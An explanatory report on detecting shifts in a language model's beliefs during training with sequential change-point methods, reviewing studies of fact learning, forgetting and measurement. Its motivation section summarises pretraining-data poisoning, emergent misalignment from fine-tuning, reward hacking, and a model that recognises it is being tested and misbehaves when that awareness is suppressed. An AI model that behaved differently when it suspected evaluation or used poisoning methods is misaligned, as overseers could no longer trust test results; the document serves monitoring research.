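# Detecting shifts in a model's beliefs during training with sequential change-point methods

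## Beliefs, checkpoints and change-points

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Those probabilities depend on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time, so the answers a model favours can shift along the way, even if nobody intended it. Sequential change-point detection is the branch of statistics for monitoring measurements as they arrive. It aims to detect changes in their distribution quickly, without too many false alarms. To apply it to training, developers would save copies of the model at intervals, score how strongly each copy favours particular statements over their rivals, and raise an alarm when a score moves by more than its ordinary variation.

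### Training steps and checkpoints

Each training step runs a batch of text through the model, measures the error in the model's predictions, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Pretraining repeats this on general text, often for hundreds of thousands of steps. Fine-tuning continues on a smaller body of chosen material, for instance to make the model follow instructions or to teach it newer facts. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during this process, and anyone who has it can question the model as it was at that point.

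Checkpoints are rarely evenly spaced. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models built for research on training. They fall between step 0 and step 143,000, with twelve in the first 1,000 steps and the later ones 10,000 steps apart. For the fine-tuned version of OLMo 2, another open model, the released checkpoints come every 60 steps and stop after 360. A delay of five checkpoints is therefore 300 steps for the fine-tuned OLMo 2 but 50,000 steps late in Pythia's training, so any guarantee about detection speed needs to be converted from checkpoints to steps.

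### Reading a belief

"Belief" here means a measured and fairly stable preference of the model for one statement over a rival. The word carries no claim about consciousness. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, work with the same idea: they pair each question with a true answer and a plausible false one (the capital of France: Paris or Marseille; the atomic number of gold: 79 or 78) and compute

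log-likelihood difference = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question).

Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 0.60 and Marseille 0.03. The ratio is 20, and the score, its natural logarithm, is about 3.0. If a later checkpoint gives 0.45 and 0.15, the score drops to 1.1, although the model would still usually answer "Paris". A count of right and wrong answers would miss this drop. The score is zero when the two answers are equally probable and negative when the false one is more probable.

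Other question formats work too. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) use prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and record the probability of "real" relative to "fictional", averaged over several phrasings.

The alternative is to examine the model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces for every word or word fragment. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from those numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and averages the result over the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind as a baseline. To build a probe for truth, researchers feed the model statements known to be true or false and fit the weights that best separate the two groups. Nutter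 and colleagues did this with unrelated factual statements, then ran the probe on sentences asserting that some person or company exists. Researchers still dispute whether such a probe detects belief or only something that usually accompanies it.

A single belief score captures only part of how a model holds a belief. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests how deeply a model believes something that researchers have implanted, such as the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F. It checks whether the claim turns up in code the model writes for a smart oven, whether the model still holds to it after arguing with a second model, and whether the claim's internal representation resembles that of true statements. Running all of these tests on a thousand statements at every checkpoint would be impractical. A belief score is quick enough to compute each time, and a drop in it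 is a reason to run the fuller tests.

### Reasons to monitor

Corrupted data is the most obvious reason. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in a pretraining corpus. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments, 72% of inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. The product is about 0.13% of documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of a modern corpus. They then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.001% to 0.1% of the text favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models' preferences moved clearly towards the favoured company. Instruction tuning later removed much of the effect, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model and under 15%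 in one with 709 million parameters. Someone who tested only the finished model could therefore miss most of the shift.

Churina and colleagues produced larger shifts. When at least 90% of the relevant training examples gave the false answer, models came to prefer it on over 55% of items; when 50% did, models preferred it on 27–33%. These models trained only on true and false versions of the test facts, which is far heavier exposure than would occur by accident. The experiment shows that beliefs can flip while overall performance holds up, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

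Fine-tuning can also change beliefs unintentionally. Nutter and colleagues studied a technique that trains a model on invented documents to install a chosen belief or behaviour. It worked, but the model Qwen3-14B also began to treat unrelated fictional things as real, which a monitor tracking only the intended belief would have missed. The probability the model gave that the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% to 53%, and for Harry Potter it rose from 1% to 55%.

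A model's existing beliefs may also affect its behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) selected 12 recent news events on which a model strongly preferred the true outcome, then fine-tuned it to answer with the false one. This induced misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that the model was not trained to produce. Updating a deployed model with new facts is much the same from the model's perspective, since the new facts contradict what it learned from older data.

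The beliefs most relevant to safety may be those about the model's own situation. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* compares an early snapshot of the model with the final one on scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. Internal features associated with fake or fictional content had become more active by the final snapshot. In one set of 100 scenarios, the final model said in over 80% of them that it was probably being tested, and it misbehaved in none. When researchers suppressed features and directions of this kind, the model misbehaved in at most 8–9% of cases, and usually fewer. Good evaluation results are harder to interpret when a model increasingly recognizes that it is being tested, so it would help to know when in training this change happened, which a comparison of two snapshots cannot show.

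### Change-points, false alarms and delay

A change-point is the time from which a series of measurements follows a different distribution. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which measurements before an unknown time ν come from a distribution f₀ and those from ν onwards come from another, f₁. A single odd measurement followed by a return to normal is not a change-point.

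Retrospective analysis looks for change-points after the whole series has been collected, which is sensible for studying a completed training run. *The Ignition Index* (2026) measured an internal statistic of Pythia-410M at 19 checkpoints and applied PELT, an algorithm that divides a finished series into segments. PELT placed a change at step 256, where the statistic's average rose from about 40 to 66. Step 256 was the tenth checkpoint, and PELT also used data from the nine after it to identify the change.

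Sequential detection uses only the readings so far, and at each checkpoint it either raises an alarm or waits for the next one. Doing without later readings is worthwhile when someone could still act on the alarm. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes 40-step fine-tuning runs, with a checkpoint saved every 5 steps, in which models learned to write insecure code and some became misaligned more broadly. On average, 93% of the task learning came before the misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping at the right checkpoint would have avoided the misalignment entirely while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

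A false alarm is an alarm when nothing has changed, and detection delay is the number of checkpoints between a real change and the alarm. Reducing one tends to increase the other. The oldest control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s, shows this trade-off simply. Its user fixes a limit and raises an alarm at the first reading beyond it. If a belief score normally averages 4.0 with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.5, a limit 2 SD below the average is 3.0, and a limit 3 SD below is 2.5. If the readings are also independent and normally distributed, the average waits for an alarm, counting the checkpoint that triggers it, are as follows.

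| Alarm limit | Checkpoints to a false alarm | Checkpoints to detect a fall of 1 SD | Checkpoints to detect a fall of 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD below average | 44 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 SD below average | 161 | 15 | 3.2 |
| 3 SD below average | 741 | 44 | 6.3 |

Tightening the limit from 2 to 3 SD makes false alarms about 17 times rarer, but a fall of 1 SD then goes unnoticed for 44 checkpoints on average, more than a fifth of a 200-checkpoint run. (Statisticians call the wait in the second column the average run length.) The chart is slow partly because it uses only the latest reading. Ten readings in a row at 1 SD below average are strong evidence of a change, yet none of them crosses the limit. Methods that accumulate evidence do better, and the best known is CUSUM (cumulative sum). They still face a trade-off between delay and false alarms. Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound on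 delay that rises with the required wait between false alarms.

Repeating an ordinary significance test at every reading does not work, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports this problem in a related setting, the automated grading of language-model output. A rolling test with no correction for repeated looks raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A method designed for continuous monitoring did so on 3%.

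### How far practice has got

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that probes for detecting misuse already run in the public versions of Gemini, though these inspect users' requests rather than changes in the model. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire built probes for reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's scoring rule without doing the task (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026). They suggest that every training run could have such monitoring.

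*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to an alarm for belief shifts during training. Every 10 fine-tuning steps, the monitor measured how far a model's activations had drifted along seven directions, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy, and used the drift to predict the share of misaligned answers. It raised a flag when the prediction exceeded 6%. Across 468 checkpoints from held-out datasets, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised a flag at or before the point where the model's behaviour became dangerous.

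Those are good numbers, but they describe traits, and each checkpoint is tested separately, much as on Shewhart's chart. The chance of a false alarm therefore grows with the length of the run. If errors were independent, a 2% false-positive rate would give a safe run of 13 checkpoints, the length Nghiem and colleagues used, a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Over 200 checkpoints, the chance would be 98%. Errors at neighbouring checkpoints probably cluster, which would lower both figures, but it is hard to guess by how much.

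Researchers have mostly applied sequential methods to language models outside training. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes change-point detection for deployed models, where users and prompts shift over time. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single answer to find the word at which the model starts making things up. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) runs CUSUM across training checkpoints, but to study grammar rather than beliefs. *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen, 2020) uses checkpoints to detect changes in the incoming data, not in the model.

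One test of change-point methods across checkpoints gives reason for caution, although it used small image models and did not study beliefs. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained networks on synthetic pictures with known underlying factors, which made it possible to date any loss of learned information. He then ran CUSUM and two similar methods on eleven signals that developers can track without labels, such as the training loss. Even the best combination of method and signal, chosen with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs (passes through the training data) of the onset in only 9 of 26 declines. Most of the signals kept improving while the networks got worse. The choice of signal was probably much of the problem, and a belief score at least measures beliefs directly.

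Searches of the preprint literature up to December 2026 found no published use of a sequential alarm on a language model's belief scores. Those searches did not cover blogs, forums or companies' internal work, so such a monitor may exist. Churina and colleagues call for this kind of monitoring, but they analysed their own checkpoints retrospectively and set no alarm.

### A running example

With no published monitor to dissect, an invented case has to carry the arithmetic. Imagine a training run with 200 checkpoints and 1,000 monitored statements, each scored at every checkpoint. Twenty of the statements really shift at some point in the run, and the other 980 never do. Raw scores differ in scale from one statement to the next, so each reading becomes a fall from that statement's own baseline, in baseline SDs:

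x = (baseline average − current score) / baseline SD.

For the score that normally averages 4.0 with an SD of 0.5, a reading of 3.0 gives x = 2. While nothing has changed, x averages 0 with an SD of 1. After a shift, it averages a positive number. In the simplest version, the readings are also independent and normally distributed, which won't be quite true of real checkpoints.

If developers track 1,000 statements over 200 checkpoints, using a Shewhart chart with the strict 3 SD limit for each, a statement that never changes has a 24% chance of crossing the limit at least once. If 980 of the statements never change, about 230 of them will raise a false alarm. If the other 20 each fall by 1 SD halfway through, about 18 of them will cross the limit in the remaining checkpoints. The developers will then have about 250 flagged statements, more than nine in ten of them false alarms.

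## Whether beliefs change suddenly or gradually in training

In the running example, the score of each of the twenty shifting statements drops suddenly and stays low. Real scores may change differently. If a belief fades over fifty checkpoints, a monitor gets only faint evidence during the first ten. If a belief shifts suddenly and then recovers, its score may look normal again before the monitor raises an alarm. The shape of a change therefore affects how quickly a method can detect it, and sometimes whether the method detects it at all. This section starts with how models acquire new facts, because researchers know much more about that than about how models lose or reverse old ones.

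### How a new fact enters a model

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a model learns facts it could not have seen before. They resumed training OLMo from several of its public checkpoints and added invented passages to the data, such as a description of a fictional government of Mars. They wrote fifteen test sentences for each of 120 passages, ranging from exact copies of a line in the passage to sentences that combined several of its facts. In separate conditions, a passage appeared ten times in the same words, ten times in paraphrase, or once, with 100 steps between repeats. At every training step, they recorded the log probability the model assigned to the correct words in each test sentence.

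The average log probability jumped after each exposure and then sank again. Even the jump took several steps, because the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) carries part of each update over into the next ones. Chang and colleagues therefore looked for the peak within 50 steps of the exposure. To track forgetting, they computed the share of the gain that remained:

share retained = (log probability now − log probability before the first exposure) / (log probability at the last peak − log probability before the first exposure).

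If the log probability of a fact starts at −8.0, peaks at −6.0 and later falls to −7.5, the model has kept 0.5/2.0, or 25%, of the gain. The decline followed a power law, steep in the first steps and flatter afterwards. Seeing the fact again builds on the earlier gain only if some of that gain remains, which may be why models know rare facts poorly.

Word-for-word repeats gave bigger jumps than paraphrases but also faster forgetting, and by step 2,000 the two had reached similar levels. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more per exposure than one with 1 billion. Surprisingly, the amount of earlier training made no clear difference. A checkpoint that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) gained about as much from a passage as one that had trained on 170 billion. A single document seen late in pretraining can apparently move a belief about a new subject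 as far as one seen early.

A monitor would miss most of this sawtooth pattern. With one checkpoint every 1,000 steps, all ten exposures could fall between two readings, and the score would show a single modest rise. If exposures continued throughout the run, the score would rise a little with each reading, so a long series of small jumps would look like a gradual increase.

In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into a billion tokens of web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. Their small models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. The share of facts recalled rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures. To explain such curves, Lu and Zhang assume that each exposure adds a little progress and that recall begins once the total passes a threshold. Under this assumption, which leaves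 out forgetting, steady progress can produce an abrupt change in a model's answer.

Language models can go through a long plateau before they learn some facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on made-up biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The tests used sentence patterns that the model had not seen for that person, so memorizing sentences would not help. In a short first phase, the model learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Its performance then stayed flat, at the level of a model that knows those frequencies but nothing about any individual. It began to link names to attributes only after this plateau, and did so gradually. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

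The network was changing during the plateau even though its scores were not, so a flat belief score does not rule out relevant changes. Zucchet and colleagues trained a second model from scratch but gave it attention patterns (the weights that determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next prediction) copied from a snapshot of the first. When the snapshot came from after the first model's plateau, the second model had no plateau. The plateau therefore seems to be the time the network needs to develop a mechanism for looking people up by name. The later, progressive phase is also hard to interpret because the curves average over everyone in the population. This average could rise smoothly because the model learns every fact gradually, or because it learns different facts suddenly at different times.

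The clearest abrupt change in this group of studies is in how a model encodes truth in general. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on pairs of simple statements, each made of a subject and an attribute. In 99% of the pairs both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random, so recognizing a false first statement helped the model predict the second. The model memorized the facts within 1,000 batches. A linear classifier, refitted throughout training, could not separate true statements from false ones until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, when the separation appeared abruptly.

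Recognizing false statements would have improved the model's predictions only slightly, which may partly explain the long delay. Ravfogel and colleagues derive a formula that puts the saving at no more than 0.08 bits per prediction when 99% of pairs are true, and raising that percentage delayed the separation further. At about the same time as the jump, the model became less confident in its memorized answers after a false statement, which suggests that the jump was more than a quirk of the classifier. Small transformers trained on natural-language facts, paired in the same way, went through the same two stages, although the timing of the second stage varied.

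Real pretraining data mixes many kinds of facts and many cues to truth, so the figure of 7,500 batches won't apply to it, though the order of events might. If a model reorganizes how it represents truth, a probe's readings could jump for every statement at once while the model's answers to individual questions stay the same, which is one form of probe drift.

### Rates of learning and forgetting

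Invented facts allow precise timing, but they don't show how often beliefs change during ordinary training. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and things mentioned in each passage of English Wikipedia, then trained models on it. The labels let them look up when a fact had appeared in training. They tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps. A fact counted as learned if the model got it wrong at one test and right at the next, and as forgotten if the reverse happened. The count for each interval included only facts that appeared in the training data during that interval.

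The model learned some facts while forgetting others. Across all intervals combined, it learned 8% of the facts mentioned in 1 to 10 passages and forgot 5.2% of those mentioned in more than 1,000. Both rates were higher for facts mentioned in more passages. The model learned most in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) was lowest. Timing also depended on the subject. Learning about countries peaked between steps 80,000 and 100,000, and learning about religions peaked between steps 60,000 and 80,000.

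Nobody had poisoned this data, so some turnover is a normal part of training. The hazard rate, the assumed probability that a belief changes at any one checkpoint, has to allow for it. The true turnover is probably higher than these figures, because the tests miss any fact that the model learns and loses between them. Gottesman and colleagues counted how often the model's answers switched between right and wrong across six checkpoints, 100,000 steps apart. Answers that switched more often were also easier to override by stating a false alternative in the prompt. A belief that changes often between checkpoints may therefore be weakly held.

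Overall accuracy does not show this turnover. The change in accuracy on a fixed set of questions equals the share newly answered correctly minus the share newly answered wrongly (*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, 2026). A gain of 3 percentage points could mean 3 points learned and none forgotten, or 20 learned and 17 forgotten. Both give the same accuracy curve, but the second is far more troubling for someone worried about particular beliefs.

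A belief can also keep strengthening after the model's answer stops changing. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, used eight models trained on web text from different years to find questions whose answers varied in probability from year to year. They then tracked those questions through the pretraining of six other models. In the second half of the checkpoints, accuracy rose 2.0 points more per tenfold increase in training tokens on the more variable questions than on the stable ones. That difference was not statistically significant once they averaged results within each of the four model families.

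Their second result concerns single questions and bears more directly on belief scores. On three sets of school and exam questions, the more a correct answer varied from year to year, compared with the wrong options, the faster the model's preference for it grew late in training. This held even among questions of similar difficulty. Because such growth need not change which answer ranks first, a log-likelihood difference could drift upwards for much of pretraining while a count of correct answers stayed flat. A baseline taken early in the run would then soon be out of date.

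Beliefs change over fewer steps in fine-tuning than in pretraining. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code numbers of 800 medical terms (ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251). The model had 2.8% right before training and learned 71.9% over 20 epochs of about 125 steps each. They counted a fact as learned at the first epoch in which the model gave the right code. This definition makes the change in each learned fact sudden, but the total number of facts learned rose steadily.

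The model learned facts sooner if it could already sometimes produce them. Before training, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi sampled 50 answers from it for each term. If at least one was correct, the model took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn the term's code, compared with 11.4 if none were. Learning peaked at 21.1% of facts per epoch in the first group and 9.7% in the second. Counting right and wrong answers would have missed much of this prior knowledge.

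### When an established belief gives way

Most beliefs worth monitoring are ones the model already has, but there is less evidence about how those change. Zucchet and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on new people quickly corrupted its stored knowledge of the old ones. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi followed 43 gene-related terms whose codes the model knew at the start. The model was more likely to lose the codes for terms that were missing from the fine-tuning data than for terms that appeared in it. This fits the idea that seeing a fact again during training helps preserve it, although 43 terms is a small sample.

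Rehearsal isn't always enough, however. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) continued training three models on the latest versions of about 9,000 Wikipedia pages. After each epoch they asked ten questions about each of 100 people and places. They counted a person or place as acquired when its average score rose to 60% or more, and as forgotten when the score fell back below 60%. Training loss declined throughout, but many of the better-known people and places were repeatedly acquired and forgotten. With some training methods, OLMo's recall reached as much as 49% at the second epoch, then declined within a few epochs.

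Some of that back-and-forth could come from the 60% threshold itself. A model with a constant, independent 60% chance of answering each question correctly would get at least six out of ten right 63% of the time, so its status would change between one epoch and the next 46% of the time, even though its knowledge hadn't changed. Real answers are more stable than that, which would lower the figure. The threshold can't explain everything, though. When Mousavi and colleagues trained the smallest model for 100 epochs on the 100 main pages alone, its average recall peaked between epochs 3 and 5 and then collapsed to a low, fluctuating level, even though the facts were in the training data throughout.

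The most relevant experiment for a belief monitor is the poisoning study by Churina and colleagues, because it set true and false answers against each other. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters for 12,000 steps on material about 52 entities. False versions made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the material. They report long periods of stable preference followed by rapid switches to the false answer. When all the versions were false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 steps. At four examples per step, that is roughly 77 examples per entity and about a million tokens, ten times the figure they give.

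Whether the underlying beliefs changed abruptly is less certain. The curves behind the claim show the percentage of items on which the model preferred the false answer. An item counts as flipped when its score, the log-likelihood difference, drops below zero, however slowly it fell. If the scores are normally distributed with a starting average of 4.0, and every score falls steadily by 0.5 per 1,000 steps, the percentage flipped depends on how widely the scores vary between items.

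| Training step | Average score | Items flipped, if scores differ by an SD of 1 | Items flipped, if scores differ by an SD of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 3.0 | 0% | 23% |
| 4,000 | 2.0 | 2% | 31% |
| 6,000 | 1.0 | 16% | 40% |
| 8,000 | 0.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 84% | 60% |
| 12,000 | −2.0 | 98% | 69% |

A steady decline in scores produces a plateau, a rapid transition and a second plateau if the items have similar scores, but a slow climb if their scores differ widely. The reported pattern could therefore reflect either a sudden change or a gradual one in which many items with similar scores crossed zero together. Churina and colleagues mention a spread of roughly 3 to 6 between questions in a related measure taken inside the network. This favours a sudden change, because a spread that wide would tend to smooth out the transition produced by a gradual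 decline.

Churina and colleagues' other results don't show whether the change was sudden or gradual. They plot the average gap between the two answers in each layer at three checkpoints. The gap worsens each time, reaching about −7.3 in the last layer under full poisoning, but three checkpoints are too few to tell a jump from a steady decline. They usually evaluated the models every 1,200 steps, with extra checkpoints early on and around the first flip. Elsewhere, a decline lasting several hundred steps would look instantaneous. Beyond 1,000 steps, the models' justifications for false answers broke down into loops and fragments, so part of the later change may be general damage rather than a change of belief. The full series of log-likelihood differences for each item would answer the question, and they computed those scores at every checkpoint.

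Training can change a model's opinions as well as its factual beliefs. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a Llama model fine-tuned on invented documents spoke more positively about reward hacking, including hard-coding the answers to coding tests, than the original model did. Comparing the model only before and after fine-tuning doesn't show whether its opinions changed suddenly or gradually.

### How measurement creates and hides jumps

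The problem with the flip curves is part of a wider dispute. Around 2022, researchers reported that some abilities appeared suddenly as language models grew larger. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the way people scored the models. As Hong and Hong (2025) summarize the argument in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, a threshold or an all-or-nothing score can make a smooth improvement look like a leap, which mostly disappears with a continuous score. For example, suppose an answer has five tokens and counts only if all five are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises evenly from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

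Even with a continuous score, whether a belief appears to change suddenly or gradually can depend on the score chosen. For example, if a model gives Paris a steady probability of 0.5 as the capital of France while the probability of Marseille rises tenfold at each checkpoint, Marseille's log probability rises at a constant rate, but its probability rises by a larger amount each time.

| Checkpoint | Probability of Marseille | Log-likelihood difference |
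|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

On the probability scale, almost nothing changes until the last checkpoint, when the probability of Marseille jumps. On the logarithmic scale, the belief in Paris declines in equal steps from the start. The logarithmic scale is usually better for monitoring because it shows the false answer becoming more likely while the model still says "Paris" nearly every time. However, it can also react strongly to a slight increase in a tiny probability, and not all such changes deserve attention.

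When a model appears to learn a fact can also depend on the format of the question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, using six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. They counted a fact as present in a format once the model's probability for the correct answer, adjusted for guessing, passed 0.6. If a model stored each fact in one place, a fact available in one format should also be available in any other format the model can handle. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test, the fact did not appear in the other format by the expected checkpoint.

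Moving the threshold to 0.4 or 0.8 hardly changed the result for that model. For a larger model with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50.3% at the standard threshold and 33.5% at the strictest, which also left fewer cases to test. So there is no single training step at which a model learns a fact. Two monitors that test the same belief in different formats could raise alarms thousands of steps apart, and both could be correct about what they measured.

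Thresholds can create jumps, while averaging tends to hide them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and tracked its loss (its prediction error) on individual tokens in a fixed set of texts. The average loss fell along a smooth curve. On single tokens, though, it typically stayed high, dropped over a limited period and then levelled off. They fitted each one with an S-shaped curve:

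loss at step t ≈ final loss + total drop × [1 − 1/(1 + e^(−λ(t − τ)))].

Here τ is the step at the middle of the drop, and λ sets how sharp the drop is. The middle 80% of the drop takes about 4.4/λ steps, or 4,400 steps when λ = 0.001. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training with different random starting points, the drops for the same tokens came at similar times, which suggests that the timing depends mostly on the text rather than chance.

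This is a better reply to Schaeffer and colleagues than Hong and Hong's experiment, which found a transition in the vocabulary of a single model with 3.6 million parameters. Loss is a continuous measure with no threshold, and the drops still appear in it. Both findings can be true, because all-or-nothing scoring can create an apparent jump in one place while averaging hides a real one in another. However, predicting a token isn't the same as holding a belief, and fitting an S-shaped curve gives a midpoint even when the decline is fairly gradual. Wang and colleagues show that their fitted curves add up to the right average, but curves of many other shapes could too.

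Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found that the loss on even a single example can combine several changes. They trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples by how their losses changed over time, and the groups matched the positions of the digits. Another skill, carrying a digit, appeared as a separate group only when they also split each loss by the direction in which the parameters had moved.

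To date the start of a breakthrough in a measurement f, they pick the step t with the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

which is the change over the next Δ steps minus the change over the previous Δ. That is a reasonable way to date a change afterwards, but a live monitor can't use it at step t, because it needs a reading from Δ steps later. It also picks out some step in any series at all, including one that contains nothing but noise, so it can't establish that a breakthrough took place.

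Averaging over statements can hide a large change in one belief. In the running example, suppose one of the 1,000 log-likelihood differences falls from 4.0 to zero, and each score normally varies with an SD of 0.5. That statement's score falls by eight SDs, but the average over all statements falls by only 0.004. Even if the scores vary independently, the average has an SD of about 0.016, so the change would be too small to distinguish from noise. Training loss averages over far more values. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, a model trained with less precise arithmetic needed 1.52 times as many exposures to learn a fact, but its loss was only about 2% worse.

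The scale of the horizontal axis can also make a change look misleadingly sudden or gradual. Researchers often plot training steps on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. In a run of 100,000 steps, a change that lasts from step 50,000 to the end fills half of an ordinary axis but only 6% of a logarithmic one, so it looks like a sudden jump at the end. A change between steps 100 and 1,000 looks gradual on the logarithmic axis, where it takes up a fifth of the width, but almost vertical on an ordinary one, where it takes up less than 1%.

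A monitor's readings are ordered by checkpoint, so uneven spacing between checkpoints also distorts how sudden a change appears. Where checkpoints are close together, as in Pythia's first 1,000 steps, a change spreads over several readings. Later in the run, where they are further apart, a change that takes the same number of steps can fall entirely between two readings.

Sparse checkpoints can also make separate changes look simultaneous. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes how BERT, an older language model, seemed to get better at using short and long stretches of context at the same time. In a variant of the model, the improvements came one after another. One possible explanation mentioned in the paper is that BERT's transition came later in training, where the saved checkpoints were further apart. In belief monitoring, then, twenty alarms at the same checkpoint need not have a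 common cause.

### Shapes to plan for

Whether a change in belief counts as sudden depends on the distance between checkpoints. If a belief changes over 1,000 steps and developers save a checkpoint every 60 steps, the change will spread over about 17 readings. If they save one every 10,000 steps, the same change will usually look like a single jump.

The safest assumption seems to be that an established belief changes gradually, over an unknown length of training, and that the change looks sudden when checkpoints are far apart. Training moves parameters in small increments, and in experiments by Chang and colleagues, repeated exposures built up a belief bit by bit. The evidence that old beliefs flip abruptly comes mainly from counts of items that crossed zero. They may still do so, since Wang and colleagues found localized drops in a measure that doesn't use a threshold, but a monitor that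 can detect only sudden changes would depend on this being true.

The table gives four shapes, with invented log-likelihood differences at six successive checkpoints.

| Shape | Example scores | Where something similar appears | Difficulty for a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | The truth direction in Ravfogel and colleagues; single tokens in Wang and colleagues, if checkpoints are sparse | Little: the first reading after the change already shows all of it |
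| Ramp | 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.5 | Repeated exposures in Chang and colleagues; possibly the flips in Churina and colleagues | The first readings resemble ordinary variation |
| Spike with decay | 0.0, 2.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | A single exposure in Chang and colleagues; recall over 100 epochs in Mousavi and colleagues | The peak can fall between checkpoints, or fade before an alarm |
| Plateau, then rise | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.6, 1.2 | New individuals in Zucchet and colleagues | A baseline from the plateau makes normal learning look like a fault |

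## Scoring a belief so that checkpoints can be compared

A fall in the score from 4.0 to 1.0 is evidence of a changed belief only if the score measures the same thing at both checkpoints. This is hard to guarantee, because training also changes how the model turns what it has learned into an answer and how it arranges its activations. Answer probabilities are the simpler score and should usually be the main one. Probes can add information that the answers leave out, but their readings can drift for reasons unrelated to any belief.

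### Answer probabilities

The log-likelihood difference is easy to compute when each answer is a single token. When an answer spans several, its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so the log probabilities add up. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is", and the model's vocabulary splits Canberra into "Can" and "berra" but keeps Sydney whole. If the model gives "Can" a probability of 0.60, "berra" after "Can" 0.95, and "Sydney" 0.10, then

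log p(Canberra) = ln 0.60 + ln 0.95 = −0.56

log p(Sydney) = ln 0.10 = −2.30

score = −0.56 − (−2.30) = 1.74.

Longer answers tend to score lower because each extra token multiplies the score by another probability below one. Comparing the same item across checkpoints cancels most of this effect, but it is still sensible to choose competing answers of similar length.

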